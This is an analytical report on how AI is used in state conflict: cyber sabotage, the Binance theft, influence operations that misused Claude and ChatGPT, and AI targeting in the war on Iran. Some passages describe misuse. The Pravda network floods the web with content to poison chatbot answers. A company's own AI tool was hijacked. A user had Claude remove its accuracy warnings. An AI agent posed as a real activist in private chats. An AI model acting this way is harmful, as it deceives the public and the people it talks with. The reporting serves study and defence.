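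A second wave hit businesses in at least 11 European countries in early November, along with three sites of the French blood service, where separate monitoring saved the stored products. France's attribution does not cover this wave, as Martin notes in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state and described the attacks as unsophisticated. This does not necessarily contradict France's attribution, because Romania reported incidents only in the second wave. The simplicity of the attacks is also poor evidence for or against state involvement, because states use simple methods when they work.

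If Iran was responsible, it seems to have gained only publicity, as there is no sign that France conceded anything. The French government summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions, and prosecutors requested international arrest warrants. Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026) describes the attacks as the first cyber sabotage on this scale on French territory.

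### Access planted in advance

Many intruders in infrastructure networks damage nothing for years. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, found in its review of 2025 that some attackers hide to prepare actions whose aims are unknown. In February 2024 American agencies disclosed that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis or war.

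States establish access to rivals' networks early because preparing an attack can take longer than a crisis lasts. An attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 shows some of what an intruder can do once inside. The attacker entered through vulnerable devices at the edge of the networks, ran software that erases data, and damaged the units that link equipment to its operators. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* describes the result as a "loss of view and control", meaning that operators could not monitor or control the equipment.

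Planted access can also stop working as owners replace machines, change passwords and fix flaws. Intruders therefore have to keep checking it, and each check risks discovery. AI agents could do much of this upkeep. Volt Typhoon kept its access without such agents, so they would add to an existing practice.

This decay could make crises less stable. Suppose that during a confrontation a government starts searching its power companies for intrusions and finds the first few. The rival that planted them now expects to lose the rest within days, which gives it a reason to use them at once. Wohlstetter and Schelling had the same worry about bombers that could not survive a first strike. The pressure to act early should be much weaker here, since a state that loses its access to a power company still has its nuclear deterrent. It would be stronger if that state's war plan depended on switching off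 its opponent's ports or railways in the first hours.

### The Binance theft

On or about October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group it also blames for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The Binance theft was larger than The Cipher Brief's total for the damage from North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2024.

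Much of the work was ordinary deception. Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews, which rely on targets being willing to open files or run software for a possible employer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack*, Binance said the hackers got into its computers through a fake interview and an AI tool. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the hack to employees having AI write software for them.

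The AI tool used in the hack belonged to the victim, Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A company that gives an AI tool access to its code and passwords has created something worth hijacking, whatever the thief's skill with AI.

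Binance founder Changpeng Zhao puts more weight on attackers' use of AI. He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI aids attackers, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026). Binance's account of this theft gives his claim little support, though the claim may be true of the industry as a whole.

The laundering was automated, though probably not by an AI agent. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) cites the tracing company Elliptic, which found that the money moved through about 12,000 wallets at a rate of one new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, 12,000 wallets take about three and a half days. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thinks people supervised an automated process. Investigators at Chainalysis, another tracing company, found that the thieves had prepared the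 steps in advance, and ordinary scripts can carry out such steps.

About $3 billion was soon frozen, leaving the thieves at most $3.3 billion. The freeze may not have cost North Korea much. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers bear the risk of a freeze. Launderers who lose money this way will presumably pay less for stolen funds in future.

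The weakest step in sabotage is getting the victim to concede something, and theft also avoids that step. Binance replaced the stolen coins from its reserves and reopened within days, so the direct loss fell mainly on one company. The harm to North Korea's rivals comes later, because stolen cryptocurrency helps pay for the country's weapons programmes, according to US officials cited in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

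### Stealing technology

Technology theft takes longer to hurt the victim, who still has the technology and may not know that anyone has copied it. CERT-FR (2026) also describes a campaign by the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's security service, against French ministries and bodies in defence, diplomacy, justice and technology. The centre used Turla, a set of hacking methods that Russian intelligence has used since at least 2004. A single theft is unlikely to change the balance of power, but twenty years of thefts might save a rival a lot of research.

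A state that steals a weapon's design may still be far from able to build it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that espionage cannot replace the experience of the people and factories that make them. AI can sort and translate the stolen files and perhaps fill some gaps in a design, but it cannot yet replace a factory's years of practice in making parts such as jet engine blades.

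Defeating a weapon is easier than copying it. GTG-20006, the apparently Russian group that stole a drone company's vision system, could help its own side without building any drones if the files showed what confuses the system. Software is also easier to reproduce than hardware, which is one reason AI developers worry about rivals copying their models. The victim of either kind of theft has to guess how much the thief learned. A cautious government will assume the worst and build more or newer weapons, which weakens arms-race stability even if the thief never manages to use the files.

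### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations often disappoint the states that run them because gaining more speed, intensity or control usually means losing some of the other two. Speed is how quickly the attacker can produce an effect, and intensity is how much damage that effect does. Control is the attacker's ability to produce the intended effect on the intended target without being discovered early.

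The trade-off arises because attackers depend on systems that other people designed and own. Finding flaws and learning how a system behaves takes time, and attackers who hurry make mistakes that expose them or spoil the effect. More damage usually requires access to more sensitive systems, which takes longer and gives the owner more chances to notice the intrusion.

Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers after more than a year of preparation, but engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did far more damage, but it also spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

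AI clearly lets attackers work faster. AI agents can get deep into a network within hours, and AI-written scripts shorten the work of attacking industrial controllers. AI may also let a small team do more damage by attacking many sites at once, though the damage at each site still depends on the equipment there.

The case that AI gives attackers more control is much weaker than the case that it makes them faster. An AI agent that picks its own commands and sometimes invents results gives its operators less control. Attackers could in principle gain control by using the time they save to rehearse on a copy of the target's system, but there is no public case of a state doing this. Defenders can also use AI to find intruders sooner, which would offset some of the time attackers save.

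The refrigeration attacks were broad but imprecise. At least 15 of about 700 sites caught fire, and it is unclear whether the attackers wanted any fires. If a fire had killed someone, France would have had to respond to a death, whatever the attackers had intended.

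## Influencing a rival's public and institutions

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive effort to change what a target population believes or does. The operators choose an audience, write and translate material, invent sources that make it look credible, get it to the audience, and measure the results. AI can help with each of these steps, but it helps most with the writing, which was seldom the hardest part.

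Accounts of these operations often confuse how much material the operators produced, how many people saw it, and whether it changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour. For example, the French advertising agency LKM Company ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. But Anthropic, whose model Claude helped write them, found that most of the articles it identified drew little reaction from real readers. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. Hardly anyone has made that comparison for an operation that used AI, so most of the evidence is about output and reach.

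### Choosing an audience

Political campaigns have long sorted voters by place, age and religion, but doing this for a whole country takes a lot of data and staff. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to sort voters across Malaysia. Anthropic found that the company's platform drew on census data and millions of voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and its operators invented intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician. Anthropic does not link the platform to a foreign government, and one request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. But a company that sells such a platform could also sell to a rival state.

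GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, also profiles individuals. It compiled dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered 399 pages of its internal documents, which present an "Intelligent Propaganda System" as its main product, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

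Goldstein and Benson wrote in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025) that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that AI propaganda was "already reshaping" how people can manipulate public opinion. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, notes that the claim that GoLaxy worked for Chinese intelligence and the military comes from the company itself. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit firms that do such work for the Chinese Communist Party. A firm that wants government contracts has good reason to exaggerate.

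### Writing and translating

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write Russian-language articles from Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts. A contractor used it to translate Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish for another Sputnik service. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write headlines, captions and voiceover scripts, some of which were broadcast. Professional editors still oversaw the work, but using Claude for sub-editing let one person do far more.

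The former Sputnik editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Several outlets repeated the same story, which made it look independently confirmed. In a case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude more like a planning staff:

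- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, under the culture ministry
- a provincial branch of the Islamic Propaganda Office, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to the Islamic Propaganda Organization

The planners of one influence campaign used Claude to write manuals, campaign plans, invented personas and lists of targets, which would otherwise have taken an office full of staff. They also used it to turn official intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, and hoped to reach 20. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the campaign attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

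Language models are making clumsy wording less useful as a clue to foreign influence campaigns. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that operators in Russia were promoting. One of its articles called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators had used ChatGPT for social media posts but not for the article, and a current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake.

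### Inventing sources

Readers tend to discount claims they know come from a hostile government, so operators try to hide the source. The Burke Institute used other people's work and names to appear credible. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute also listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts as affiliates, and none of them had heard of it.

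A more ambitious Russian operation hired real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls it Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed Latin American think tank. Local researchers produced most of the think tank's work and apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operators also made fake audio clips. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

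Dark Clark did most of its work without AI. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and those reports helped OpenAI catch them. An Iranian operation exposed at the same time depended on AI much more. It invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing articles a few years ago. OpenAI thought the operators might be a company working for hire but could not identify them.

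Some operations target institutions directly. Anthropic linked one, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, deliberately keeping the Emirates out of both speeches. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic could not confirm that any of this reached its intended audience. But an operation aimed at a UN council or a parliamentary committee needs to convince only a few dozen people, so audience size is a poor measure of its importance.

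### Getting the material seen

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main challenge, distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case that supports this. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts from one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed post got over 150,000 views and the least-viewed got 57.

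OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to follower counts, since one account had over 600,000 followers and the other had 827. The bigger account had roughly 725 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, so something else also mattered, perhaps the wording or X's recommendation system. Still, both posts came from the same model and the same prompt. Operators who have only new accounts can't overcome their lack of followers by writing more.

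State broadcasters already have audiences, and Anthropic found that, across the nine operations in its report, state media such as radio and television had the widest real reach. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. The operator also had Claude score the station's staff and recommend whom to dismiss.

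### Planting claims in chatbot answers

Operators can also try to reach people through chatbots. The Pravda network republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels on websites in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people visited the sites, so some researchers suspect that the sites are meant for the programs that collect text for AI models and search engines.

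Two studies from 2025 differ on how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5 percent of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when few reliable sources discuss the subject.

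The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested claims that Pravda was already pushing, and some of its questions assumed that the claims were true. Its figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, but it shows that the method can work. The risk should be greatest for obscure or very recent events that reliable outlets have not yet covered. Both studies tested chatbots from 2025, and newer models may search for and weigh sources differently.

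### Measuring reach with the Breakout Scale

Operators have reason to exaggerate their results. Some of Dark Clark's reports credited the operators with events they had not caused. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but the platform could produce artificial views, so a client would have learned little from that number.

Outside investigators usually rate an influence operation's reach on a six-category scale. Nimmo designed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) because investigators can see messages spreading while an operation is running, but can rarely see changes in belief.

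- Category One stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two either reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the communities where it began.
- Category Three spreads among several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four reaches mainstream media.
- Category Five gets repeated by a celebrity, politician or other prominent person.
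- Category Six leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves rate the operations they discover. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese campaign in the table.

| Operation | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts attacking US tariffs and technology policy | One | Little or no visible engagement |
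| Malaysian election platform | Two | Several platforms, but no sign of spread to real communities |
| Three Iranian institutions | Three | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and other platforms |
| International Burke Institute | Low Three | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Four | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets |
| Iranian fake journalists | Four | Nearly 100 articles in small and medium outlets |
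| Dark Clark | Five | Public response from a politician |
| Russian state-media desks | Not stated | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a broadcast |

Dark Clark's rating shows how indirect the effects can be. According to their own reports, the operators posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The hoax succeeded in drawing a political response abroad, but the politician may already have held this view, and there is no sign that the suggestion became policy.

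Publication also does not guarantee readers. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that an outlet that carried the fake Iranian journalists' work had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

The scale also underrates operations that don't need a large audience, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but a person inside Iran who confided in the fake activist could have suffered far more than someone who scrolled past an article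 from a Category Four operation.

### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can measure directly whether a message changes beliefs, because researchers randomly assign who receives it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and measured how far participants' agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

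Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, a gap of roughly three points. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with one model remained.

The models persuaded mainly by presenting many factual claims. Training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but inaccuracy would not deter a propagandist. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. This is evidence against the value of the precisely targeted propaganda that GoLaxy promises, although profiles could still help an operator decide whom to contact.

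Real elections can be harder to sway. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for a candidate in conversations with voters before national elections. In the United States, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard so much about both candidates.

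People in these experiments agree to take part, are paid, and focus on one argument for several minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post from an unknown account for two seconds, then see a friend's reply that contradicts it. Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation shifts people's views by ten points, and that an operation reaches 100,000 people but only 1 percent of them have one. The average shift among everyone reached is 0.1 points. If 40 percent of the effect lasts a month, 0.04 points remain. The experiments are therefore better evidence about AI agents that talk to people at length, as the false activist did, than about fake accounts that post slogans.

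### Failure and slow damage

The best-known field evidence concerns the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts before the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with records of what appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of the heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study covered only Twitter, and the operation predated today's AI, but better-written posts from AI would still have reached mostly people who already agreed with them.

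Recent cases mostly fit this pattern. Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no real engagement, although it shut down several operations before they could build an audience. AI companies know only about the operators they catch using their models. ChatGPT refused when an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to polish a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI found that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own machines, where American companies cannot monitor them.

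Others argue that the damage accumulates, because people who keep encountering fakes gradually stop trusting genuine news, officials and elections, even if no single fake persuades them. This is plausible, and studies of a single post or campaign would not detect it. But trust also falls because of real scandals, domestic politicians and poor government, so a decline in trust is not evidence of foreign success. The argument is useful only if it leads to a prediction that researchers could check.

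One way to check is to compare towns that have good radio reception with similar towns that hills or distance leave without it. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2014) did this for Serbian radio in Croatia. In villages that could receive it, more people voted for an extreme nationalist Croatian party and more anti-Serbian graffiti appeared. The broadcasts were meant for Serbs and were not a covert operation, but their effect on Croats who overheard them was the opposite of what Serbia would have wanted. Researchers could make the same comparison for trust in government around Radio Lengo Songo.

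Governments rarely wait for evidence that an influence campaign worked before they respond. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Officials suspected Russia of backing the campaign, but nobody had shown how many votes it changed. The court's decision disrupted the election whether or not the videos had persuaded anyone.

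## Finding and striking military targets faster

Targeting is the process by which militaries find targets, confirm what they are, choose which to hit and check the results. AI has sped up the early steps much more than the later ones. Most of the public evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026.

### From sensor data to damage assessment

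Targeting starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Analysts use the data to identify possible targets, such as a missile launcher or a headquarters. Staff then rank the targets and match each one with a weapon. A commander approves or rejects the strike, often after military lawyers have reviewed it. Afterwards, analysts compare new images with old ones to judge whether the strike destroyed the target and who else it harmed.

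A mobile launcher is hard to find before it moves. A building stays in place, but its use may have changed since an analyst last looked. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that most military AI is meant for unknown or moving targets. American planners usually take fixed targets from a list that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, has compiled over decades.

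The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Maven combines the data in one program, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose munitions. According to Albergotti, it reduces hours or days of work to minutes. It also uses language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents.

Maven has been fast but much less reliable at recognizing objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions are probably better, but if software suggests many targets and a large share are wrong, the people who check them have more work.

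### Where the time goes

The illustrative times below are for a strike on one target, before and after AI makes the first two steps 24 times as fast.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting data and identifying the target | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Ranking and planning | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Verification and approval | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Strike | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Damage assessment | 4 hours | 4 hours |
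| Total | 12 hours | 6 hours 15 minutes |

The total falls by only about half, because AI has not changed the other steps. The effect on a whole campaign can be smaller still. If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day and spend an hour on each target, they can verify 240 targets a day. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, 760 go unverified. To verify all 1,000, the reviewers could spend only about 14 minutes on each.

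Munitions also limit how many targets a force can strike. A force that can deliver only 300 weapons a day gains little from a list of 1,000 targets, except a better choice of which to hit first. Verification is the easier limit to relax, because commanders can order reviewers to work faster but can't quickly produce more missiles.

### Maven in the war on Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in its first 24 hours, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The total reached 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from suggesting a target to storing its record.

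The first-day figure is a poor measure of how fast AI finds targets, because many of that day's targets had probably been on Central Command's list for years. The pace also fell, with the month's total of 13,000 averaging about 430 a day, less than half the first day's rate. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that few listed targets remained.

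But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism applies to the leaders more than to the software. They could use Maven to hit targets sooner, but not to work out how many they had to destroy to make Iran give in.

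### The strike on the school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, around 10:45 on the first morning, about an hour after the bombing began. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily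 on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

Accounts of the strike differ on how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti blamed the people who built and reviewed the target list. On this view, more AI might have saved the school, because a computer comparison of old and new images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed that it was there.

A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to AI. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, but after the strike it added features that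 look for such inconsistencies.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a different failure, citing three people who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

The outdated record explains why the school was on the list, and the other accounts offer possible reasons why nobody removed it. Bloomberg's sources describe people who trusted the software to warn them, while CNN's describe people who ignored its warnings. Both could be right if they refer to different staff or programs. The difference matters because Palantir's new warnings can help prevent another such strike only if someone acts on them.

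AI did not create the error, and a slower staff using the same database might have made the same mistake. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for confirmation. Faster targeting also needs more people to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

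The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, or whether reviewers asked for a computer comparison of the images. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

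Claude's role is uncertain too. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, a much larger role than the summarising that Albergotti describes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the government has acknowledged using another model, Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, a Palantir executive said in October that the Pentagon, by then in a legal dispute with Anthropic, had already replaced the company's AI.

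Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, a military can't know whether its software is making its strikes more accurate or less.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has helped most in the last part of a drone's flight. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Some drones can now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, a hit takes on average five to ten drones without the guidance and fewer than two with it.

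Software that looks for targets by itself has been less useful. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. One developer's estimate is limited evidence, but it fits Maven's poor results in bad visibility.

Drones have generally made ground attacks harder in Ukraine, because vehicles that gather near the front soon come under attack. Drones have also made surprise attacks cheaper. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers parked thousands of kilometres from the front.

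### The temptation to strike first

States can have strong reasons to strike first even without nuclear weapons. On the morning of June 5, 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. In a crisis like that one, a government that waits may lose its own aircraft.

Mobile forces used to be safer because an attacker could not find them in time, and faster targeting could take away some of that safety. If a state needs six hours to hide 200 missile launchers, an attacker that can find and destroy ten an hour will destroy 60 before the rest are hidden. At 30 an hour it will destroy 180, and a war that looked too damaging to fight may now look winnable. The launchers' owner can make the same calculation, so it has a reason to disperse them, or even fire them, at the first sign of trouble. This is a conventional version of what Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise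 attack, and it would be far more dangerous if the launchers carried nuclear weapons.

Speed could also tempt a government into a war of choice, because its leaders expect to win before the rival can respond or the rival's allies can help. Iran is a warning against that expectation, since months of fighting followed the first day's strikes on 1,000 targets. But a leader who wants a war may still focus on the first day's strikes.

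The same tools can help a defender. Software that finds missile launchers can also spot troops massing near a border, so an attacker is less likely to achieve surprise. An invading army has to move and concentrate, which makes it easier to see, while defenders can often stay hidden. Black expects military AI to make forces more lethal and possibly alter the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend.

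Aircraft in the open, ships in port and headquarters at known addresses make an early attack attractive, however good the defender's own software is. States can make one less attractive by building shelters, keeping spare command posts and spreading their forces out in peacetime. Spreading them out during a crisis is riskier, because a rival may see it as preparation for an attack.

### AI advice on going to war

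AI could also influence the decision to start a war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. An automated defence could respond to a threat by itself, for example if two states' underwater drones clashed or software retaliated for a cyberattack. Alternatively, leaders could decide themselves but rely on a system's predictions or recommendations.

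In the spring of 2026 an AI system's error nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an American intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. This account, including one source's remark that the intelligence "almost started a war", comes from *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a Straits Times article that relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources.

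That may be an exaggeration. In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, inspectors found nothing, and there was no war. Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots, but a chatbot lets one analyst produce a convincing report quickly. In 2026 the two countries' forces would also have met during a war.

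Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output. They argue that fluent language models make it worse because users imagine that a system that writes like a person also has a person's judgement. They also say that such models "always make things up", even when the answer happens to be right. That claim is not much help to a commander, who needs to know how often a system is right on the kind of question at hand.

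There is good evidence for the bias itself. In a 1999 experiment on a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events the computer failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when their own instruments contradicted it. In Bloomberg's account of Minab, staff similarly treated the lack of a warning as reassurance.

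Knowing a little about AI may make automation bias worse. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias appeared among those who knew somewhat more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI.

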